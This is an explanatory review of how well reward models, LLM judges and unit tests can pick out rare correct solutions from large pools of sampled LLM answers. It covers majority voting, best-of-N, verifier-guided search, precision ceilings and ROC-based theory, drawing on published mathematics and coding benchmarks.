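# Can reward models find the few correct solutions among many wrong ones?

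## What does it mean to find a rare correct solution?

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem. In repeated sampling, a user gives the model one problem hundreds or thousands of times, collects the solutions and submits one of them. Almost any solution will do if the problem is easy, but on a hard problem the model may succeed only three times in a hundred. The user then has to pick one of the three correct solutions from among ninety-seven wrong ones without knowing the answer.

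A verifier is anything that picks among candidate solutions by scoring, accepting or rejecting them without access to the reference answer. A reward model is a verifier trained to give a numerical score to each solution or each step of it. Most evidence on how verifiers perform when correct solutions are rare comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to grade, and from open models of modest size.

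### Solve rate and coverage

A sample pool is the set of N solutions that one model independently generates for one problem. The solve rate p, also written as pass@1, is the probability that a single sample is correct on that problem. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems in a test set for which at least one of N samples is correct. It is the highest accuracy that a method that only selects can reach, because such a method can only return solutions already in the pool.

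Solve rates vary widely from problem to problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would reach 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A few samples cover the easy problems, so a larger pool can add coverage only on the hard ones, where correct samples are scarce.

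Suppose a model generates 100 samples for one problem, and three are correct. Forty give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model misread the same word each time. The other 57 give many different wrong answers, none of which appears more than twice. The estimated solve rate is about 3%, and the problem counts towards coverage at N = 100. Ten samples drawn at random from these 100 would include a correct one with a probability of about 27%. Selection can matter only in mixed pools like this one, which contain at least one correct and at least one incorrect solution.

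A random pick from this pool is right 3% of the time. An oracle, an imaginary selector with a list of the correct samples, is right every time. Any useful real selector falls between the two. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) uses the same two reference points for source programs that a model reconstructs from compiled code. It fixes the pool before any selector runs, so a difference between two selectors can't come from luck in the sampling.

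### The majority vote

The simplest selector ignores the reasoning and counts final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed returning the most common answer, even if it appears in well under half the samples. This method needs no trained verifier. They hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per problem, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

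In the invented pool the hypothesis is false, and the vote returns the wrong answer by 40 to 3. More sampling doesn't help. Ten thousand samples would contain roughly 300 correct solutions and roughly 4,000 copies of the shared mistake, so the vote would be even more certain to return the wrong answer. A problem is minority-correct when the pool contains the right answer but the vote returns a wrong one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) noted early on, in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, that the vote may fail when most reasoning paths go astray and only a minority are reasonable. They used a verifier to weight the votes.

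### Four kinds of verifier

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described the method that later work at OpenAI and elsewhere followed. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions to GSM8K problems, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Then they trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the second model scored highest, a rule called best-of-N.

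A verifier trained this way is called an outcome reward model. It is usually a language model with its next-token prediction layer replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A known flaw in the training data is that some solutions labeled correct reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

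A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the labels. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied each solution's step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is correct, so one bad step makes the whole score low. A ten-step solution with 0.95 at each step scores 0.60, and changing one step to 0.05 lowers the score to 0.03.

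Human step labels are expensive, and many later process reward models do without them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to have a model continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. This rate doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct. On a problem with a 3% solve rate, a correct first step that most attempts share would get a value near 0.03, because the model usually goes wrong later.

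A third sort of verifier writes before it scores. In the method of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, a language model reads the problem and the solution, writes out a critique, and then answers whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to the token "Yes" is the score, averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques. Their showpiece is a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair. A reward model that only outputs a number gave this solution 0.999. The critique-writing verifier found the slip and gave it 0.0015. (It's an example picked to illustrate the method. On a harder problem from MATH, again with a wrong solution, the gap was narrower, 0.827 against 0.438.)

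Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier to check solutions, but one can also prompt an ordinary language model to do this, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may then give only a verdict, without a score. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines its verifiers as language models that reason in writing about a problem and a solution, then accept or reject the solution. If such a judge accepts several conflicting solutions, some other method has to choose among them.

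Mechanical checkers involve no learned judgement. A proof checker such as the one in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, tests whether each inference in a formal proof follows from the rules. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. (Comparing a final answer with the answer key is mechanical too, but that is how experimenters grade a verifier. A verifier proper has no key.)

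Proof checkers are about as reliable as anything in this field, and tests are noticeably less reliable. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Tests can also be too easy to pass. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that fewer than 1% of its model's samples passed the example tests for a problem. With a million samples per problem, that still left thousands of programs to choose from, and a solution also had to pass hidden tests.

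### From scores to a choice

Once every sample has a score, best-of-N looks only at the top one. The weighted vote, the remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. If each correct sample in the invented pool scores *a* and each copy of the popular mistake scores *b*, both positive, the weighted vote picks the right answer only when

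3*a* > 40*b*, that is, when *a* is more than 13.3 times *b*.

This requirement is hard to meet. If the scores are probabilities, three correct samples can total at most 3, so the forty wrong ones must average below 0.075 for the right answer to win. If each of the forty got 0.438, the score the critique-writing verifier gave its wrong MATH solution, they would total 17.5. At 0.0015 each, they would total 0.06, and the right answer would win easily. The product rule of Lightman and colleagues can also produce a large enough gap, since the two ten-step solutions above differ by a factor of 19, but only if the verifier detects the bad step in nearly all of the forty.

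Best-of-N makes a different demand. The scores of typical samples don't matter to it, and it needs one correct sample to beat every one of the 97 wrong ones. Four sets of invented scores show how the two rules come apart:

| Scores in the invented pool | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 samples equal | Wrong, 40 to 3 | A random pick, right 3% of the time |
| Correct 0.9; popular mistake 0.3; other mistakes 0.1 | Wrong, 12 to 2.7 | Right |
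| Correct 0.9; all mistakes 0.05 | Right, 2.7 to 2.0 | Right |
| Correct 0.9; all mistakes 0.01, except one copy of the popular mistake at 0.99 | Right, 2.7 to 1.38 | Wrong |

In the second row, the verifier ranks all 100 samples perfectly, but the weighted vote still returns the most common wrong answer. In the last row, the verifier is right about 96 of the 97 wrong samples by a huge margin, but its one mistake makes best-of-N return a wrong answer. So a poor result from either rule doesn't show whether the verifier can tell right from wrong, and it helps to know which rule an experiment used.

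Wang and colleagues observed something close to the first row, where the weighted vote gives the same result as the plain vote. They weighted each PaLM-540B solution by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length. These probabilities were nearly the same for all solutions, and accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for simple counting. When they divided each answer's total by the number of samples behind it, leaving only the average score, accuracy dropped to 22.1%, so nearly all the success of the weighted vote had come from the counting.

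A trained verifier can add more than that. Li and colleagues compared the plain vote, the verifier alone and the weighted vote on pools of 100 solutions, with a verifier trained on 1,000 questions from each task. On GSM8K solutions from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the vote got 80.0%, the verifier 65.9% and the weighted vote 82.3%, so using the verifier to weight the vote added only 2.3 points. On CLUTRR, a test about family relations in short stories, the vote got 43.8%, while the verifier and the weighted vote each got 95.9%, so the verifier must have often overruled the most common answer. Neither set of figures shows how rare correct solutions were on the problems where the verifier improved on the vote.

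### The needle in the haystack

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3 models and found that for some GSM8K and MATH problems, 1% or less of the solutions were correct. Coverage kept rising as they drew more samples, but the accuracy of majority voting and a reward model levelled off at around 100. They argued that a selection method would have to solve these "needle-in-a-haystack" cases, a term they introduced to this literature, to get the full benefit of repeated sampling.

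Iyengar expresses the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists, times the chance that the selector picks it if it exists. With a good mechanical checker the second factor is close to one, so extra sampling solves almost every problem for which it produces a correct candidate. But most mathematics is written in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check. There, a larger pool raises the first factor mainly by adding problems like the invented one, with a handful of correct samples among many wrong ones. If no verifier can recognise the correct samples, the extra computing solves almost no additional problems.

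In their survey, Liu and colleagues more or less assume that a verifier can recognise rare correct solutions. They write that selection with reward models, unlike voting, can identify the correct solution "regardless of its model generation probability". That describes what a reward model is for. We need experiments to find out whether existing reward models can do this when the probability of generating a correct solution is 3%, or 0.03%.

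A verifier discriminates, in the sense used here, if it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem for reasons other than how common their answers are. A high success rate doesn't establish this, because on most problems in a typical test the most common answer is also the right one, so a verifier that merely favoured common answers would do about as well as a majority vote. A verifier usually reads one solution at a time and can't count the pool, but it can still favour common answers. It is generally a language model too, and it may miss the mistakes that the model writing the solutions tends to make. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A verifier that missed the solver's common mistakes would give the forty copies of the popular mistake high scores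 and the three correct solutions low ones, yet it would still appear to discriminate well on every problem where the majority was right.

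## What did tests on large pools of samples find?

Before 2025, three experiments ran verifiers on pools of hundreds or thousands of solutions, and their results look contradictory. In the 2021 experiment, accuracy fell beyond a few hundred samples. In the 2023 one it kept rising up to 1,860 samples, and in the 2024 one it barely changed between 100 and 10,000. The experiments used GPT-3, an early GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are now outdated. Two studies from 2025 investigated what goes wrong, using open solvers with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

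### A peak at 400 samples

Cobbe and colleagues normally gave their verifier 100 solutions per problem but also tried larger pools of GSM8K solutions, with 6-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 as both solver and verifier. Best-of-N accuracy rose until the pool held about 400 solutions, then declined. Each extra sample may be correct, but it may also be a wrong solution that outscores every correct one, and past 400 the harm from these wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues called these wrong solutions adversarial, although they came from ordinary sampling and nobody had designed them to fool a verifier.

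One reason may be that the verifier had not seen many of the solver's rare mistakes in training. If the solver made some mistake on a training problem once in a thousand attempts, the verifier's 100 training samples for that problem had less than a one-in-ten chance of including it. Another clue came when Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and a verifier helped even when it was far smaller than the solver. They suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" and did little thorough checking. Such heuristics can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones and still fail on an unusual one.

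They also found that letting several top-scoring solutions vote partly fixes the problem. With 100 samples the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about 30. Voting protects against a single freak score. In the last row of the table of invented scores above, where one copy of the popular mistake scores highest, a vote among the top four returns the right answer by 3 to 1. But the right answer usually needs several copies near the top to win a vote, so a lone correct solution among 3,200 is unlikely to win.

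### Step scores on 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a fine-tuned GPT-4 model. They compared majority voting with choosing the solution that a reward model scored highest, using two reward models also fine-tuned from GPT-4. On the full pools, majority voting solved 69.6% of the problems, the outcome reward model 72.4% and the process reward model 78.2%. The process reward model's lead widened as the pool grew. Weighting votes by its scores did not noticeably improve on choosing its highest-scored solution.

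The process reward model got 43 more problems right than the vote did. So on at least 43 of the 152 problems that the vote missed, it chose a correct answer over a more common wrong one, which it couldn't have done by just agreeing with the majority. Those correct answers weren't necessarily rare, though. A correct answer given by 30% of the samples would lose the vote to a wrong one given by 35%.

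Lightman and colleagues give examples of a reward model finding very rare correct solutions. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solver succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so roughly two of the 1,860 solutions were correct, and the process reward model gave its top score to a correct one. The researchers picked this problem to illustrate the method, along with others that had solve rates from 1.7% to 5.8%. They also write that the reward model "regularly" found correct solutions at low single-digit solve rates, but they don't give a count.

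They also printed some failures. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with their original contents. The correct answer is 1/3, but the solution gets 1/6 because it overlooks that Bob has two balls of the color Alice moved. The reward model did not detect the error.

On the easiest fifth of the 500 problems, ranked by solve rate, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, a mild version of the decline reported in 2021. The process reward model's accuracy held steady on the same samples. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth.

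A smaller test used 100 samples per problem on exams newer than the models' pretraining data. On American Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than the vote, by 11 points in calculus. On problems from the AMC, a harder mathematics contest, it scored 49.1%, compared with 32.8% for the vote. The process reward model beat the vote on every exam and scored 53.2% on the AMC. Both reward models helped most where the most common answer was usually wrong.

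### Ten thousand samples

Brown and colleagues tested larger pools, sampling 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, best-of-N and weighted vote, and the method that improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. At 10,000 samples, 126 of the 128 pools held a correct solution, about 20 more than at 100 samples, and this method picked a correct answer from 53, about one more.

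The vote's plateau is no surprise, but the reward model could in principle have done better. It was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer on all sorts of requests. Brown and colleagues chose it for its high reasoning score on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, give that score as 97.3, compared with 86.9 for a version of GPT-4. But best-of-10,000 depends on the few highest-scoring wrong solutions in a pool, and RewardBench barely tests for these because it compares only two responses at a time.

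How far does the result reach? Brown and colleagues saw the same plateau on GSM8K and with the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so it isn't peculiar to one solver or one set of problems. But they tested one reward model, with 8 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. Their abstract states the plateau for "reward models" in general, and that is more than the experiment can support. (They also graded the reasoning in some correct GSM8K solutions by hand and found most of it valid, so a better verifier would presumably have had something to detect.)

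### Why the results of 2023 and 2024 differ

Lightman and colleagues trained their reward models very differently, to withstand the kind of solution that had caused the decline in 2021. In each of ten rounds, they sampled new solutions, ranked them with the current process reward model, and sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to human labelers. They retrained the model between rounds. Only about 14% of the solutions in the resulting dataset end in a correct answer. Most of the rest are wrong solutions that an earlier version of the model had rated highly.

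In smaller simulations, the large reward model took the place of the human labelers. Selecting convincing wrong solutions for labeling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting solutions at random. When only the labels differed, reward models trained on step labels had higher best-of-500 scores than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested.

The 2023 reward models also learned from solutions by the same model whose solutions they later ranked. The process reward model's training set included 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, and the remaining 500 were used for evaluation. ArmoRM had no such training on Llama-3's mistakes. Training on the solver's output can't be enough by itself, because the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was trained that way too.

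The tests also differ in difficulty, which depends on the solver as well as the problem. In Lightman and colleagues' 2023 tests, the vote alone solved 69.6% of the problems, whereas no selection method got far beyond 41% with Llama-3-8B on problems from the same collection. The extra coverage between 100 and 10,000 samples comes mostly from problems with solve rates around or below 1%, and Lightman and colleagues could improve on the vote without solving many of those. They didn't plot coverage, so we can't tell how many correct solutions their reward model missed.

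The two experiments share neither a solver nor a reward model, and the 2023 reward models were also much larger, so there is no way to apportion the difference exactly. A comparison by Li, Cao and colleagues helps a little, because it crosses two solvers with two reward models. Both reward models come from the developer Skywork. One scores whole solutions and builds on Llama-3.1-8B, and the other scores steps and builds on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 samples per problem. (OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.)

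| Solver | Test | Majority vote | Best-of-32, outcome scores | Best-of-32, step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 57 | 47 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 16 | 18 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | 31 | 31 | 34 |

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, replacing one reward model with the other changes the result by 15 points, from well below the vote to above it. So a plateau or a failure with one reward model is weak evidence about the next. But the better reward model on Llama's solutions is the worse one on Qwen's. On MATH-500, each reward model fell below the vote on solutions from the model family it was built on, which is what one would expect if verifiers tend to miss their relatives' mistakes. (Four cells of a table can't establish that,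 and the 3-point gap on Qwen's solutions is small enough to be noise.)

In a separate test with ten samples per problem, Li, Cao and colleagues tried ArmoRM and three other reward models on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to MATH-500, and all four did worse than the vote.

They also sorted questions by how many of ten trial samples were correct. Best-of-32 did worse than the vote on easy questions and better on hard ones. The 2023 outcome reward model had shown a similar pattern, doing worse than the vote on school exams and better on the AMC. Part of this is automatic, since the vote fails on nearly every question with a very low solve rate, so best-of-32 can hardly do worse there.

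### When the verifier prunes

Verifier-guided search uses the verifier at every step, rather than once after the solver has finished, as best-of-N does. The solver writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and the solver continues from the best few. If the verifier can recognise a promising start, the solver spends less computation on solutions that are likely to fail, which should matter most on hard problems.

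Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, and the paper measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The verifier therefore only had to keep at least one path to the right answer, without having to pick a final answer.

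With one sample, search beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K with a process reward model. By 16 samples repeated sampling had overtaken search, and at 32 it led by about 5 points. Another test, on MATH, used a verifier trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. In that test, repeated sampling overtook search at 4 samples and led by about 20 points at 32.

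Search fell furthest behind on hard problems, where it ought to help. With DeepSeekMath and the same kind of verifier, search at 32 samples trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels and by 23.9 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues removed the hardest level from the training data, the gap on that level grew to 32.8 points.

They then traced each failed search back to the step where it had gone wrong. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the test, the solver had produced partial solutions that could still succeed, but the verifier had discarded all of them. This happened more often when viable partial solutions were scarcer. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as viable if the solver reached the right answer at least once in 4 attempts to finish it on GSM8K, or in 16 attempts on MATH. A partial solution with a 3% chance of success would pass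 the 16-attempt check only 39% of the time, so the percentages are least certain for partial solutions that rarely succeed.

One of Yu and colleagues' remedies was to replace the verifier's strict ranking with a nearly random draw that favoured high scores only slightly. On MATH, the share of steps at which some viable partial solution survived rose by 6.1 points, and on the levels held out of training it rose by 11.2. Some of the gain may come from variety, which the measure rewards because it requires only one viable survivor among eight. Still, mostly ignoring the ranking wouldn't have helped if it had identified viable paths well. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger verifiers or more training data would fix the problem.

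### Rare mistakes and rare successes

For each question, Li, Cao and colleagues took the wrong solution with the highest reward and counted how many samples in the pool shared its final answer. For most questions, fewer than five did. They call this an "inverse long-tail phenomenon" and conclude that reward models are poor at scoring infrequent wrong answers. They hypothesize that this is because reward models train mainly on pairs of one right and one wrong response, which cover a small part of what a solver can write. Larger pools contain more unusual solutions outside that part. This would also explain the 2021 decline.

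An experiment with temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, supports the same conclusion. As the temperature rose, best-of-N accuracy fell, while coverage and majority-vote accuracy held steady until the highest temperatures.

The count alone doesn't show that a reward model overrates infrequent answers, because such answers can make up most of the wrong ones. In the invented pool of the previous section, 57 of the 97 wrong samples have answers that appear at most twice, so a verifier that scored at random would rank one of those 57 highest among the wrong samples 59% of the time. On an easy question with no popular mistake, the figure would be close to 100%. The count would have to be compared with what random scores produce. The hypothesis is also at odds with the worry that verifiers share the solver's common mistakes and so overrate popular wrong answers, though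 both could be true of different questions or different reward models.

Li, Cao and colleagues built a remedy called CRISP. At its core is the weighted vote, computed on normalised scores, so that

total for an answer = number of solutions with that answer × their average score.

Suppose one wrong solution scores 0.95 and forty correct solutions average 0.5. Best-of-N may well return the wrong one, but adding up the scores for each answer gives the correct answer 20 and the wrong answer 0.95, so the correct answer wins. If instead the solution scoring 0.95 is the only correct one and the other forty all reach the same wrong answer, the totals are the same and the correct answer loses. The formula uses only an answer's frequency and average score, so it cannot distinguish a rare correct answer from a rare wrong one with the same high score. Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method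 works better when the solver produces the correct answer more often.

With the step-scoring reward model on MATH-500, CRISP reached 67% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and 76% on Qwen2.5-3B, above both the vote and best-of-32. A weighted vote with the same reward model got only 62% and 60%, about the same as best-of-32, so adding up scores can't explain CRISP's gain by itself. Adding up scores helped more with the outcome reward model on Llama's solutions, where it raised accuracy from 47% to 53%, still below the plain vote's 57%.

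The rest of CRISP also favours common answers. After each round, it takes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions from the dominant answer groups and has the solver continue from them. If the right answer appears once and depends on a different opening, the next round is less likely to produce it again.

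## How reliable must a verifier be when one solution in a hundred is correct?

The rarity of correct solutions is enough to explain some of the failures on large pools. When wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1, a verifier that seldom errs can still accept more wrong solutions than correct ones, just as a screening test that seldom errs will flag mostly healthy people if the disease is rare enough.

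### Accepting and rejecting

Take a verifier that accepts or rejects each solution separately, and let the model's solve rate on the problem be p. The verifier's true-accept rate t is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false-accept rate f is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. For a random sample, the chance of a correct accept is tp and the chance of a false accept is f(1 − p). The share of accepted solutions that are correct, known as the precision, is therefore

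precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), about 95% of the solutions it accepts are correct when half of all samples are correct (p = 0.5), but only about 15% are when one in a hundred is (p = 0.01). In the latter case, out of 10,000 samples, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones.

Before the verifier runs, the odds that a sample is correct are 1 to 99. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, where t is the fraction of correct solutions the verifier accepts and f is the fraction of wrong solutions it accepts. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, t/f is 18 and precision is about 15%. For 90% precision, the odds must reach 9 to 1, so t/f has to be 891. If t stays at 0.9, f must fall to about 0.001. Raising t to 1 while f stays at 0.05 would increase precision only to 17%.

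Now let the user draw N samples and submit a random one of those the verifier accepts, or fail if it accepts none. Write s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. It accepts at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and whichever accepted solution the user submits is correct with a probability equal to the precision. Iyengar gives the product as

success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

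The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success can approach the precision but never exceed it. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling. The table compares two verifiers with t = 0.9 on a problem with a 1% solve rate.

| Samples | Chance that the pool holds a correct solution | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 16% |
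| 100 | 63% | 15% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% | 90% |

With five samples, the two verifiers are almost equally useful, although one makes fifty times as many false accepts. Five samples rarely include a wrong solution that either verifier would accept. Iyengar proves that false accepts reduce the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false-accept rate, so their effect stays small until N approaches 1/f.

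In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued that there is such a ceiling when unit tests are the verifier. More sampling can't change the probability that a program which passes the tests is wrong. So if a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, no amount of sampling lets the weak model catch up. They checked this on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger test suite to judge correctness. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

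How do real verifiers compare with the required 0.001? Iyengar measured eight language-model judges on MATH-500 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average they accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. That multiplies the odds by only 1.8. If those rates held on a problem with a 1% solve rate, fewer than 2% of the accepted solutions would be correct. (Combining several judges isn't a sure remedy, because they share many errors.)

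A verifier's false-accept rate also depends on the solver. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs are wrong when the model is weaker. These findings can both hold because that share also depends on how often the model writes a correct program. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right on 5% of its attempts and the strong one on 90%. With the false-accept rates above, 78% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

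Reward models show a similar effect, but it's easier to fix. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 reward models Iyengar examined passed wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong solutions from its 8B counterpart. After he adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each solver's correct solutions passed, only 9 did so, which is about what chance would give.

### Raising the passing score

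Users can set a reward model's passing score, or threshold, as high as they like. Raising it lowers f, but also lowers t. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots t against f over all thresholds. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that much of the theory of best-of-N assumes an accurate verifier. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and proves that, on a single problem, accuracy depends only on the solve rate and the ROC curve.

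In rejection sampling, the user keeps drawing samples until one passes the verifier's threshold. If each sample passes with probability s, this takes 1/s samples on average. At a 1% solve rate, that is about 17 samples for the verifier with a false-positive rate of f = 0.05 and about 100 for the one with f = 0.001.

As the threshold rises further, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. That slope is the ratio t/f among the highest scores. At a 1% solve rate, a slope of 99 gives a limit of 50%, and a slope of 891 gives 90%. If some correct solutions score higher than every possible wrong one, the limit is 100%. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as the pool grows, but under weak assumptions rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of samples.

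With few samples, accuracy depends on the end of the ROC curve where the verifier accepts nearly everything and rejects only the worst solutions. A verifier can be good at that and bad at ranking the best-looking solutions. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy is measured up to a given sample budget, it could still eventually reach 100% or fall to zero with more samples. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy could still either reach 100% or stop improving. On one GSM8K question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the solver, they found that verifiers that did equally well with few samples diverged with more. So a test on pools of 5 or 10 solutions is a poor guide to how a verifier will do on pools of 1,000.

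A strict verifier can also lower the success rate when samples are few. Iyengar studied a software agent's attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues. A language model estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. When there was only one attempt, requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and had no others to accept.

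### One correct solution against ninety-nine

Best-of-N has no threshold, so its success depends only on whether a correct or a wrong solution has the highest score. Let y be the score of a random correct solution and H(y) the chance that a new sample, right or wrong, scores below y. For continuous scores and independent samples, Iyengar's formula is

success = N × p × the average of H(y)^(N − 1).

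Any of the N samples may score highest. For a given sample to be both correct and chosen, it must first be correct, which has probability p, and then outscore the other N − 1.

Suppose a verifier must pick the one correct solution from a pool that also contains 99 wrong ones. Suppose also that its scores for correct and wrong solutions each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that correct solutions score 2.5 points higher on average. A random correct solution then outscores a random wrong one about 96% of the time. But the highest of the 99 wrong scores is typically about 2.5 points above the wrong solutions' average, which is about what an average correct solution scores. The verifier therefore picks the correct solution only about half the time.

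(Treating the 99 comparisons as independent would give 0.96^99, or about 2%, which is far too pessimistic. All 99 involve the same correct solution, and if it happens to score high it wins nearly all of them at once.)

The verifier would be right 90% of the time only if the averages were 3.9 points apart and it judged about 99.7% of pairwise comparisons correctly. The difference between 96% and 99.7% looks minor on a test that compares two responses at a time.

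At the same solve rate, 1,000 samples contain 10 correct solutions and 990 wrong ones. The verifier with a gap of 2.5 points now succeeds 88.5% of the time. The highest wrong score rose by about 0.7, but the highest correct score rose by about 1.5, because the highest of ten scores is well above a typical one. The accept-or-reject verifier with f = 0.05 gained almost nothing from the extra samples, because at 100 samples it was already close to its maximum success rate.

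This improvement depends on the scores of correct and wrong solutions having equal spreads. Suppose instead that the scores of wrong solutions have a standard deviation of 1.3, perhaps because the verifier scores some of them very low and others very high.

| Gap between averages | Standard deviation of wrong scores | Pairwise wins | Success, 1 correct and 99 wrong | Success, 10 correct and 990 wrong |
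|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 96% | 50% | 88.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 94% | 26% | 40% |
| 2.9 | 1.3 | 96% | 38% | 62% |

In the last row, a larger gap restores the pairwise win rate to 96%, but success is still well below that in the first row. So two verifiers with the same pairwise accuracy can differ in success by more than 26 points on the larger pool.

### Competition between the tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) presents a general theory based on this comparison of highest scores. The theory separates the effects of the pool's initial growth from those of growth without limit.

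With two samples, the verifier has a real choice only if exactly one is correct. If it wins such comparisons with probability w, going from one sample to two changes success by p(1 − p)(2w − 1), which is positive whenever w exceeds one half. In a very large pool only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter, that is, how quickly high scores become rare in each group. The two conditions are independent, so there are four phases:

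| From one sample to two | In the limit of a very large pool | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises | Tends to 100% | Steady improvement |
| Success falls | Tends to 100% | Decline, then recovery |
| Success rises | Tends to 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Success falls | Tends to 0% | Steady decline |

(There is also a borderline case, in which the tails are so evenly matched that success settles somewhere in between.)

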